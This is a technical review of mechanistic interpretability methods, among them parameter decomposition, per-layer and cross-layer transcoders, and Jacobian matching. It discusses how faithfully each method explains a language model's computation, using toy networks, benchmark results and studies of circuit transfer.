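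The full training objective is a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalizes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in output under the most damaging masks the search finds | Passing the any-combination test in bad cases |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in output under random masks | Passing it in typical cases |
| Importance minimality | High importance values | Using few subcomponents per input |
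| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many inputs | Separating unrelated computations |
| Remainder size | The squared entries of $\Delta$ | Making the subcomponents themselves add up to the weights |

The fourth loss, the frequency loss, is new in VPD. Two unrelated computations can sometimes share one rank-one matrix, and importance minimality does not favor separating them, because splitting the matrix in two does not reduce the number of important pieces on any input. The frequency loss grows slightly faster than linearly with how often a subcomponent is important, so one subcomponent that is important half of the time adds more to the loss than two that are each important a quarter of the time combined.

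The importance values come from a separate transformer that reads all the target model's hidden activations. Going by the sizes listed in the paper, it has more than 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the target model. Which subcomponents count as important on an input therefore depends on a network that nobody has explained. The any-combination test restricts this network's contribution, because the network can only set the masks' lower limits, and the output is supposed to stay the same for any mask values above them.

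### Results on a language model

The target model, trained on general text, has four layers and 67 million weights. VPD decomposed 24 of its weight matrices, with about 28 million weights in total, and left out the matrices that translate between words and activations. It started with 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. On average, 205 of these (2.1 percent) had an importance above zero at any one position in a text.

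Bushnaq and colleagues then measured how well the model predicts new text with different masks and without the remainder. The loss in the table is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word), so lower is better. The last column shows what share of the target model's training compute was enough to reach each loss.

| What stays on | Validation loss | Share of training compute |
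|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The second row shows that the remainder contains little that matters, so the sum is informative here. The fourth row is closest to what a reader of the explanation would rely on, the 205 or so subcomponents labeled important. With only these switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training. The gap of 0.23 means it typically gives the correct token about a fifth less probability. Random masks do better because they leave many "unimportant" subcomponents partly on, and these evidently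 still help.

A better score in the fourth row would not necessarily mean a better explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues report that they could make that score almost perfect by training on it directly, but the decomposition could then score well without being faithful, like the lookup table. They treat the adversarial score as the main evidence of faithfulness, and the results on it are mixed. The KL divergence from the target model was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would score at most about 10.8, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents make the predictions far worse than uniform guessing.

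The decomposition did not split mechanisms into ever narrower pieces as more subcomponents became available. When the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number ever active stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a somewhat stricter count than the one above. For transcoders, the number of active features grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

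Repeated runs gave less consistent results. The researchers ran VPD five times with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for matrices that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.28. Untrained subcomponents scored 0.01, so the runs had found some common structure, but most subcomponents had no close match. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored between 0.61 and 0.81, although their features are vectors, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a list of subcomponents describes only one of several valid ways to divide the computation.

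### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders imitate a network's layers, but their weights do not have to add up to the original model's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four of the model's MLP layers (the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers) with transcoders and compared the increase in loss with VPD's. For a given number of active units, VPD increased the loss less. Because a VPD subcomponent and a transcoder feature differ in size, they counted active units in three ways, and the result held for all three.

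However, the comparison was biased toward VPD, because the researchers had trained it to reproduce the model's final outputs, which is close to what the comparison measures, but had trained the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations. When they retrained the transcoders on the final outputs, VPD's lead disappeared. The best comparable transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, against 0.42 for VPD.

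A transcoder in a later layer can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain errors from earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained on one kind of input and tested on the other raised the loss by 1.6 to 3.5, because they had learned to compensate for particular errors. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 with both kinds of input, and also when only one layer at a time was replaced. VPD scores worse than transcoders tested on the kind of input they were trained on, which Bushnaq and colleagues say is expected of a more faithful explanation. A poor explanation would also score worse, so the stronger evidence for VPD is that its score changed little when the input changed.

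### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent really does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. The researchers tested this on emoticons. They found a subcomponent in the third layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that favors the letter "o":

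$$W' = W + (\vec{U}_{\text{new}} - \vec{U}_{\text{old}})\,\vec{V}^{\top}$$

The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o". This result supports the account of when the subcomponent is active and where its output goes, which the any-combination test does not check.

The team tested the edit's precision by comparing it with LoRA fine-tuning of the same matrix. They measured side effects as KL divergence from the original model, both on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon and on general text. Fine-tuning on 10 examples had a better trade-off than the hand edit near emoticons but a worse one on general text. With 947 examples, fine-tuning was better on both, even though it involves no understanding of the mechanism. The researchers call the edit a proof of concept and the example cherry-picked, because they chose a task that seemed to depend on only a few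 specialized subcomponents.

Christensen and Smith made a similar edit to GPT-2-small by suppressing one or two rank-one directions. This made the model much less likely to output a particular athlete's sport but had little effect on unrelated facts. The model still output "Tiger Woods" when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had removed the link from athlete to sport but not the reverse link.

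### Whether mechanisms add

All three methods assume that a network's mechanisms combine by addition in weight space. Outputs do not usually combine that way. If $A$ and $B$ are components that each have weights in two successive layers, then even without any ReLU the combined network computes

$$(A_2 + B_2)(A_1 + B_1) = A_2A_1 + B_2B_1 + A_2B_1 + B_2A_1$$

The first two terms are what the components compute separately, and the other two appear only when both components are on. These last two terms vanish in the natural split of the absolute-value network because the two components use different units. In the lookup table, the components interact strongly. For the input 3, $\theta_3$ alone outputs 3, $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ alone outputs 0, and together they output 0.

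Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that Olah and others questioned this assumption in a 2025 report and named APD as a method that depends on it. Braun and colleagues partly defend the assumption by citing theoretical work according to which a network can't hold more mechanisms than it has weights, so weight space has enough dimensions to give each mechanism its own direction. Bushnaq and colleagues add that any combination of components is a set of weights that the original architecture could have had. A transcoder, by contrast, has a different architecture and can represent computations that the original could not perform.

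Neither argument shows that trained networks keep their mechanisms separate. The any-combination test provides more direct evidence, because harmful interactions between components would change the output under some masks. VPD passes the test under random masks, with moderate losses, but fails it under a long adversarial search. The test also gives no evidence about interactions among components that are all important on the same input. Bushnaq and colleagues have begun to study how subcomponents interact inside neurons, and they find signs that the interactions are simpler than they might have been, but describe the evidence as far from definitive.

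### Interference in the weights

A decomposition that accounts for every weight must also account for weights that do nothing useful. Networks often store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. One toy network stores five features in two dimensions by pointing them at the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart, so reading one feature also picks up about 31 percent of each neighbor's value. This interference does little harm because few features are active at once.

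The connections between features contain the same interference. Shi and colleagues explain that the measured connection between two features mixes the intended one with contributions from every feature that overlaps them. In a report they label low-confidence, Olah and others found that a toy model reproduced the pattern of weights seen in a one-layer language model. For one feature, the real connections and the interference were similar in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

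A decomposition that adds up to the weights must therefore include the interference, but it doesn't have to explain it. VPD can put interference into the remainder or into subcomponents that it marks as unimportant. It is not trained to match the target model's hidden activations, because a perfect match would reproduce noise that has no bearing on the output. It is unknown whether VPD separates the useful connections from the interference. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested this on a network in which the interference is known in advance.

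### How much robustness to demand

Interference also makes the any-combination test too strict if researchers apply it without limits. Suppose that 10,000 inactive mechanisms each add a small disturbance of 0.01 to an output, half upward and half downward. In a random subset, these disturbances mostly cancel, and their sum is typically below 1. But an adversarial search can switch off all the downward ones and keep the 5,000 upward ones, which add up to 50 and change the output drastically, even though each mechanism has little effect on its own.

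Bushnaq and colleagues do not want to reject a decomposition for this reason. They concede that the inactive mechanisms are slightly involved in producing the output, so an explanation that omits them is only mostly faithful. They accept the omission because it makes the explanation far shorter and affects only very rare combinations. They suggest basing the standard on which components someone would really remove in practice, and on which inputs. Someone who removes the biology subcomponents to make a model forget biology is very unlikely to choose a combination tuned to the noise in an unrelated sentence. A systematic flaw is more dangerous because it would change the model's behavior on many inputs.

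To find systematic flaws, the researchers evaluate a decomposition with an adversarial search that must use the same settings for a whole batch of texts. The divergences of 0.83 to 40.2 come from such searches on batches of 128 texts. Noise in a single text therefore cannot explain the collapse after 160 steps, because the same settings did great damage on average across the batch. The researchers say that the decomposition is less robust than they would like and that much higher robustness is probably achievable, but they do not yet have a satisfying answer to how much is enough.

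## Agreement on familiar inputs

A transcoder's weights don't have to sum to any of the target model's weights, so the first evidence that it explains the model is that the two give similar outputs on ordinary text like the transcoder's training data. Researchers score this similarity in several ways, and the scores can conflict.

### Three scores for one prediction

Top-answer agreement is the share of prompts on which the target model and the explanation give the highest probability to the same next token. KL divergence compares the probabilities they give to every possible next token. Added loss is the explanation's average negative log-probability for the token that comes next in real text, minus the target model's.

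Suppose the target model continues "The cat slept on the" with "sofa", "bed" or "roof", and two explanations predict its probabilities:

| | sofa | bed | roof | Same top answer? | KL divergence | Added loss if the text says "sofa" | Added loss if it says "bed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | | | | |
| Explanation A | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.05 | No | 0.003 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
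| Explanation B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.69 | −0.59 | 2.20 |

B scores higher on top-answer agreement, but A's KL divergence is about 200 times smaller. Added loss also depends on the text. If the next word is "sofa", B's added loss is negative because B gives that word a higher probability than the target model does. This isn't evidence that B is faithful. If the next words followed the target model's own probabilities, the average added loss would equal the KL divergence. Real text doesn't follow them exactly, so an explanation can lower its added loss by correcting the model's mistakes.

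Researchers also measure reconstruction error, which compares the outputs of a single layer rather than those of the whole model. It is the squared difference between the layer's real and predicted outputs, usually divided by the variance of the real outputs.

### From a transcoder to a replacement model

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to trace circuits through a language model's MLP layers. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a transcoder takes the activations $x$ that enter a layer and predicts the layer's output $y$ in two steps:

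$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one feature. The matching row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction the feature reads, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it writes. The function $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero. Training minimizes the squared error $\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2$ plus a sparsity penalty on active features. A transcoder may have 262,000 features, of which about 50 are active on a typical token.

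In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer $\ell$ is a sum over the features $f^{k}$ of all layers up to $\ell$:

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,k \to \ell} f^{\,k}$$

Researchers build a replacement model by running the target model with every MLP layer's output replaced by the transcoder's prediction. They leave the attention layers unchanged. Later layers then receive activations that contain errors from earlier predictions.

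Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model for an 18-layer model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features. The transcoder's normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent, and the replacement model gave the same top answer as the target model on 50 percent of prompts. To leave out "boring" tokens, they had kept only prompts that the target model answered correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so the 50 percent figure is not an estimate for ordinary text as a whole. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives it as the reference figure.

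*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Its replacement model for Qwen3-0.6B matched the target's top answer 98.7 percent of the time. However, the prompts came from a few fixed templates for managing an AI agent's memory, and one template left only four possible answers: add, update, delete or none. The two percentages measure agreement on such different inputs that comparing them gives little evidence about which transcoder is better.

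Loss measurements show a similar gap between MLP layers and their replacements. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing sparse approximations of these layers significantly increase a model's next-token loss.

Because the match is imperfect, Ameisen and colleagues trace circuits in a local replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt. It keeps the target model's attention patterns fixed and adds the transcoder's error back at every layer. Its outputs then match the target model's exactly, but so would those of a transcoder with random weights, since $\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$ for any $\hat{y}$. The exact sum in parameter decomposition has the same weakness.

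### Rankings that reverse in real models

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders in Gemma 3 4B with the model's own neurons. They switched off all but the few dozen most active neurons in each layer, then trained a linear map to correct the layer's output. This method gave a lower KL divergence from the target model than the transcoders did, but a substantially higher reconstruction error. They found the same pattern in other models.

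Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture improves reconstruction without mattering to the model's behavior. But the comparison favors the neurons in one respect, because the linear map was trained partly on KL divergence, whereas transcoders are usually trained on reconstruction error. The training objective also determined the result of the comparison between transcoders and VPD.

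In a joint report by five organizations from August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared these measures with a third, the replacement score. This is roughly the share of the influence on an answer that researchers can trace through features back to the prompt rather than to an error correction. Fine-tuning GPT-2's transcoders on the whole model's outputs reduced the KL divergence, and adding a direct linear path from each layer's input to its output reduced reconstruction error, but neither change improved the replacement score. A developer who tracked only one of these measures could report progress when the others had not improved.

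### A feature for one data point

Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder with zero error on its training distribution could still have learned a different function from the target's. Olah built a small example in which this nearly happens.

The target takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two units per number, $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$. Most numbers in the training inputs are zero, and the rest are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs recovers the target's own units almost exactly.

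Olah then repeated one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, until it made up 5 percent of the data. The new transcoder had a feature that does not exist in the target:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

One of the transcoder's features is active when the input resembles $p$, and it outputs a multiple of $p$. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The target does not treat $p$ specially and handles each of the three ones in $p$ separately. The transcoder still has features for the three individual numbers, but they have tilted so that they are inactive on $p$.

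A version small enough to work by hand shows why the error is hard to notice. The input is three non-negative numbers, so the target returns it unchanged. The datapoint feature is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which writes to all three outputs. The other features are $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$ and its two counterparts, each of which writes only to its own output.

| Input | Target's output | Transcoder's output | Active units in the target | Active features in the transcoder |
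|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0.9) | (1, 1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |

This transcoder is exact on $p$ and on every input with at most one nonzero number. If each number is nonzero 5 percent of the time, two or more are nonzero in about 0.7 percent of ordinary inputs. The average error is therefore small, even though the output for (1, 1, 0) is completely wrong.

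As the second row shows, the transcoder needs only the datapoint feature on $p$, whereas copying the target would take three active features. Olah's sparsity penalty for each feature levels off as its activation grows, so the total approximately counts active features, and the penalty for one is about a third of the penalty for three. This reduction recurs every time $p$ appears. Without repetition, $p$ would appear too rarely to justify its own feature, and without a sparsity penalty there would be no reduction. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, their product determined whether datapoint features formed.

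Something similar may happen when researchers use transcoders to explain how a model does arithmetic. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe earlier evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Transcoders instead produce lookup-table features, each for a narrow combination of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These features can reproduce the model's answers on each prompt while missing the geometry that connects them. However, nobody has a complete account of the real mechanism to compare these features with.

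*Sparse Transformer* (2026) removes this difficulty with a network designed so that the output of each MLP layer is a sum of a few known vectors. Researchers can measure directly how close an explanation's vectors come to the true ones. The study compared a transcoder, which models how a layer computes its output from its input, with a sparse autoencoder, which only breaks down the output. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower, and its vectors were also closer to the true ones, with an average cosine similarity 52.6 percent higher.

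### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The third row of the table suggests a stricter test. When the last number falls from 1 to 0.9, only the last of the target's outputs changes, but all three of the transcoder's outputs do. The Jacobian is a matrix that records these local slopes, meaning how much each output changes for a tiny change in each input. At $p$, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{target}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

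The outputs at $p$ are identical, but the slopes show that the transcoder produces each output from all three inputs. Olah trained with an added penalty equal to the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices, which is 6 here. For a large layer, calculating the whole matrix would take too much computation, so the method compares the effects of small changes in random directions, which gives the same result on average. In the toy model, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, but some of the remaining features were still slightly tilted.

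Comparing Jacobians also avoids the symmetries that spoil a comparison of weights. An active ReLU unit contributes a slope equal to its input weight times its output weight, so rescaling or reordering the units leaves the Jacobian unchanged.

Olah presents the method as preliminary and describes two problems. First, a transcoder can artificially improve its match by adding features with large weights and very negative offsets. These features are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty, but they produce large slopes. Second, a perfect match may be undesirable in a network with superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian will contain one large component for that feature and nine small ones left over from the others. An exact match would require the transcoder to reproduce the small components too.

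The slopes also describe behavior only very close to the inputs tested. Two layers that compute the same function in different ways have the same slopes everywhere.

Transcoders match slopes poorly on real models. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the transcoder's Jacobians and the original layer's. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely copy a single neuron of the original layer. The other features alone scored about 0.05, and they also varied more between training runs. When the researchers trained two transcoders of a million features each that differed only in random seed, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run.

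Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), compared transcoders' Jacobians with the originals in the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues had studied. The match seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew larger. Ameisen and colleagues had found that larger cross-layer transcoders had lower reconstruction error and more often gave the target's top answer. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different kinds of transcoder, but it suggests that a larger transcoder can agree better on familiar inputs while matching the response to small changes less well. One reason for the poor match is that a transcoder's Jacobian can't have more independent directions than the transcoder has active features, and sparsity keeps that number low.

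### A two-step network explained in one step

Olah's transcoder replaces one layer and makes mistakes on rare inputs. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce every layer's output on every possible input and still leave out a step of the computation. Georg Lange and co-authors showed this with a hand-built network in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026).

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer has four neurons:

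$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, then $e = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If they are equal, both $e$ and $f$ are 0. The first pair of neurons therefore adds up to 1 exactly when a XOR b is true, and the second pair does the same for c XOR d. The second layer has a single neuron:

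$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

It equals 1 when both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own place in the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. The network needs the connection from the first layer to the second to compute its answer.

The researchers trained two kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the layer outputs perfectly. The per-layer version copied the two steps, and its second-layer feature read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. With enough pressure toward sparsity, the cross-layer version had no active features in the second layer and used eight features in the first as a lookup table. Four of them activated on the four input combinations that make the expression true and wrote the values of both layers directly. The other four each activated in a case where one XOR was false and canceled the corresponding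 values.

A feature of the first kind can be written as $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$. It equals 1 when $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. For that one input, the target's two steps add up to the same expression:

$$i = e + g - 1 = (a - b - 1) + (c - d - 1) - 1 = a - b + c - d - 3$$

So the feature gives the right final value and the right slopes, and even comparing how $i$ responds to small changes in this input would not distinguish one step from two.

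Olah suggested that if two algorithms had to match in memory after every step, they would probably be the same. In the XOR network, the cross-layer transcoder matches the output of each layer, but it can calculate the second layer's output from the first layer's input. A per-layer transcoder is more constrained because it must calculate that output from the second layer's own input.

### Why the training objective favors shortcuts

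Several layers in a row often strengthen the same feature, and a per-layer transcoder represents it again in each one. Cross-layer transcoders reduce this repetition, which makes the explanation easier to read. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues used per-layer transcoders and found a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. But the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two sets then reinforced each other. They note that the cross-layer version hides this interaction, and that it is unfaithful if the target model really works this way.

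Lange and co-authors argue that the training objective treats a repeated feature and a genuine intermediate step alike, and penalizes skipping either one only slightly. Some features must be active in the first layer to reconstruct that layer. Letting them also write to later layers adds a smaller penalty than activating new features there. In transcoders that only limit the number of active features, the extra writing doesn't count toward the limit. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues used, the penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's write directions joined into one vector. If a feature writes with strength 1 to each of $N$ layers, that length is $\sqrt{N}$, whereas the lengths for $N$ separate features would add up to $N$. With 16 layers, the totals are 4 and 16.

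A shortcut usually needs more features in total than a step-by-step calculation, because it must treat each combination of inputs separately. That could make shortcuts impractical for complicated behavior in a large model, and the researchers concede that 16 inputs may not be representative. Still, the objective does not reward the transcoder for keeping an intermediate step.

Scores on familiar inputs give little protection against choosing a transcoder that skips steps. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders matched the target's top answer more often than per-layer ones. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that the two kinds behave very similarly in image classifiers. Both stay close to the original when they replace only late layers and get worse when they replace all layers. A developer using these scores would choose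 the cross-layer version or have no preference, whether or not it skips steps.

### Indirect evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model, so Lange and co-authors looked for side effects of skipping. They trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. The first layer of the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The counts were similar across layers in the per-layer version, so the pattern was not just a property of GPT-2's activations.

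They then traced what contributed to the top answer on several dozen prompts in Gemma-2-2B. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up steadily through the network. The two types of transcoder came from different developers, so differences in training might explain some of the contrast.

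Their most detailed case is the MIT software license, a passage the model has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma predicts "sell". The per-layer transcoders showed that two groups of features contributed. One promoted forms of "sell", and the other was active on lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more such verbs. The second group was also active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, so it was not specific to the license. Suppressing this group changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a license the researchers had made up.

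The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these verb features. Its graph connected the answer almost directly to individual words in the prompt, as if the model had looked up the next word. The two explanations therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model combines memory with general grammar. The effect on the invented license favors the per-layer account, but the researchers acknowledge that the model might use a lookup table here and that the intermediate structure might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

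Shabalin and Piotrowski add preliminary support from two public cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the original model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, although a real feature spread over many neurons would not resemble any single neuron either.

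One reader of an online version of the study said that the toy example would be more convincing if it included inputs other than +1 and −1 on which the cross-layer transcoder gave wrong outputs. Lange agreed that the test would be useful but said that faithfulness means more than success on such inputs. Another reader argued that a single layer can compute the whole XOR expression, so a one-layer account might be acceptable. Lange replied that the real circuit has two steps, and that the purpose of a transcoder is to show how the original model solved the task, which perfect reconstruction alone does not do.

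The same reader thought the license case might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. Lange answered that the objective encourages such omissions and that more case studies were in progress. For now, the license example can't show how common these omissions are.

The researchers had suggested penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to, which would remove the $\sqrt{N}$ discount. In another comment, a reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers. The experiment was informal, but if the result holds up, the discount is probably not the main reason that features concentrate in early layers.

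### What a good or bad score rules out

Poor agreement on familiar inputs is enough to reject a replacement model as a complete account of the target's behavior. It doesn't refute every circuit found with that model, because a single error in a chain of steps can change the final answer. Ameisen and colleagues found that many traced steps held up when they intervened on the target, despite the 50 percent match.

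Good agreement limits how often the explanation can be badly wrong on inputs of the same kind. If the KL divergence averages 0.01, it can be 1 or more on at most 1 percent of inputs, because a larger share would push the average above 0.01. If the top answers match on all of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, the true rate of disagreement is below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. With either result, the explanation could still fail completely on a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 inputs. Testing more prompts would tighten these limits, but in the XOR network the researchers had already tested every input the network was built to handle, and the explanation with a missing step scored as well as the complete one.

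## Agreement on unfamiliar inputs, and on every input

A wrong explanation can match the target model on familiar inputs and fail elsewhere. Suppose someone studies the absolute-value network only on inputs between 0 and 1 and concludes that it returns every number unchanged. That explanation is also correct for inputs between 1 and 10, but it gets the sign wrong for inputs between −1 and 0. Both ranges are unfamiliar, so whether an off-distribution test exposes the error depends on which inputs the tester chooses.

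*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) builds this dependence into its definitions. It treats an explanation as a simpler model used to answer questions about the target. To judge one, a researcher must specify a distribution of questions, a class of permitted explanations and a measure of error. An explanation can do well on one distribution and badly on another.

A test's strength depends on which rival explanations it can rule out. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies this idea to proxy tasks, which researchers use as stand-ins for a larger goal. Success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if explanations that fail at the goal would also fail on the proxy. In the example above, testing inputs from 1 to 10 would rule out the explanation that the network never returns more than 1, but not the explanation that it returns numbers unchanged.

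Agreement on a single input rules out very few unfaithful explanations. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a circuit whose outputs match the full model's at one input only because the two functions happen to cross there. Adding more of the model's connections to the circuit can worsen the match at that input while bringing the circuit closer to the model overall.

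### Bracket matching

In an early demonstration, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues studied small transformers that complete sequences of brackets. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, and an inner bracket had to close before the one around it, so ([]) is valid and ([)] is not. The researchers trained the models on 200,000 sequences nested at most ten deep. They scored the models on closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening brackets, where a model has to work out which type comes next.

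Each model had two layers with one attention head per layer. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position and takes most of its information from the positions that match best. The trained models resembled a human-written algorithm for the task, in which the first layer computes how deeply each bracket is nested and the second finds the most recent unmatched bracket at the current depth.

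The researchers simplified the second layer in several ways. One version kept only the few directions in which the queries and keys varied most across 1,000 training sequences. Another, called one-hot attention, did not change the queries and keys but gave all the attention to the best match. The table compares these versions with the target on new sequences. A pattern means the order of opening and closing brackets, regardless of bracket type.

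| Test sequences | Target model's accuracy | Four-dimensional queries and keys | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns with different bracket types | 100% | Almost always the same prediction as the target | Close agreement |
| New patterns, no deeper than in training | Nearly 100% | Much less agreement | Close agreement |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Much less agreement | Less agreement, and slightly higher accuracy than the target |

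Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that four dimensions contain everything the second layer's attention needs, and would wrongly expect the model to fail on many new patterns. One-hot attention misleads in the other direction, and only on deeper nesting, where the target often gives the most attention to the right bracket but also too much to others. One-hot attention removes this distraction. Someone who tested new patterns but not deeper nesting would have called the one-hot version faithful.

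The main directions in the queries and keys seem to record coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, which may be enough for easier sequences. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 where the target succeeded. Friedman and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The 1,000 sequences may have contained too few cases that depend on the finer features, in which case a broader sample would help. Or the finer features may cause little of the variation in the vectors even though the model's behavior depends on them, so a method that keeps only the largest variation would discard them even with a broader sample. A narrow sample cannot explain the failure of one-hot attention, which the researchers defined without data.

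### Code and language models

The same team trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. But agreement did not noticeably fall on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training. The researchers suggest that in code written by people, the surrounding text is often enough to predict the next bracket, so a model depends less on exact nesting.

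The gap between Java and the other languages was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and keywords. For repeated names, simplifying one head that seems to copy earlier text reduced agreement to 75 percent on Java and to as little as 61 percent on the other languages. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one head at a time, so simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps.

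Circuits in larger language models also depend on the inputs. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote variants of four standard tasks that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. They found a separate circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested it on other variants of the same task. Their circuit score is

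$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly a network prefers the right answer to a wrong one. $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model.

Both circuits transferred in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. One task lists which object is in which box and then asks what one of the boxes contains. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object on the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

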